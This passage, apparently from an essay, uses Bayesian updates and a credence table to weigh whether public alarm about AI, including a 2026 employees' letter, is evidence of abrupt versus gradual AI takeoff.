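A figure as low as 0.3 makes sense mainly for the basement version of abrupt takeoff, in which a secret project gives experts little to be alarmed about. But takeoff could also be abrupt after years of well-known but fairly modest products, if one of them suddenly became able to improve itself. In that case, an early alarm is about as likely as in a gradual takeoff. The table divides the 50 percent between the two versions so that the average chance of an alarm is still 0.3.

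| Takeoff | Credence before the alarm | Chance of an early alarm | Credence after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, from a secret project | 33% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Abrupt, after years of public products | 17% | 0.7 | 23% |
| Gradual | 50% | 0.7 | 70% |

The probability of abrupt takeoff as a whole still drops to 30 percent, but only because a secret project has become less likely. The other abrupt scenario, sudden self-improvement at a well-known company, has become more likely, so the public's worry is no reason to fear it less.

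The table also treats the alarm as evidence of something people could already see. ChatGPT had shown that leading AI would not stay hidden before most of the warnings began. Suppose an alarm comes only after impressive public AI, and then with a probability of 0.8. If such AI appears early with a probability of 3/8 before an abrupt takeoff and 7/8 before a gradual one, the chances of an alarm are 0.3 and 0.7, as before. But a person who has seen ChatGPT has already lowered their probability of an abrupt takeoff from 50 to 30 percent. The alarm that follows is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change that estimate. Counting it as fresh evidence would wrongly lower the estimate to about 16 percent.

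The two probabilities should therefore be close together for anyone who has already taken ChatGPT into account. The one for gradual takeoff should arguably be slightly higher, since useful products that keep improving give worry more time to spread. If it is 0.7 and the one for abrupt takeoff is 0.6, the chance of abrupt takeoff falls from 50 to 46 percent. A much wider gap would be hard to justify from the alarm of 2023 alone, because most of the signers interviewed were thinking about misinformation and lost jobs.

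The employees' letter of 2026 may even be evidence for an abrupt takeoff. Its signers worried that AI would soon automate AI research, which is the mechanism usually proposed for one, and they worked where they could see whether that was happening. If the probability of such a letter were 60 percent before an abrupt takeoff and 50 percent before a gradual one, the letter would raise a 50 percent credence in an abrupt takeoff to about 55 percent.
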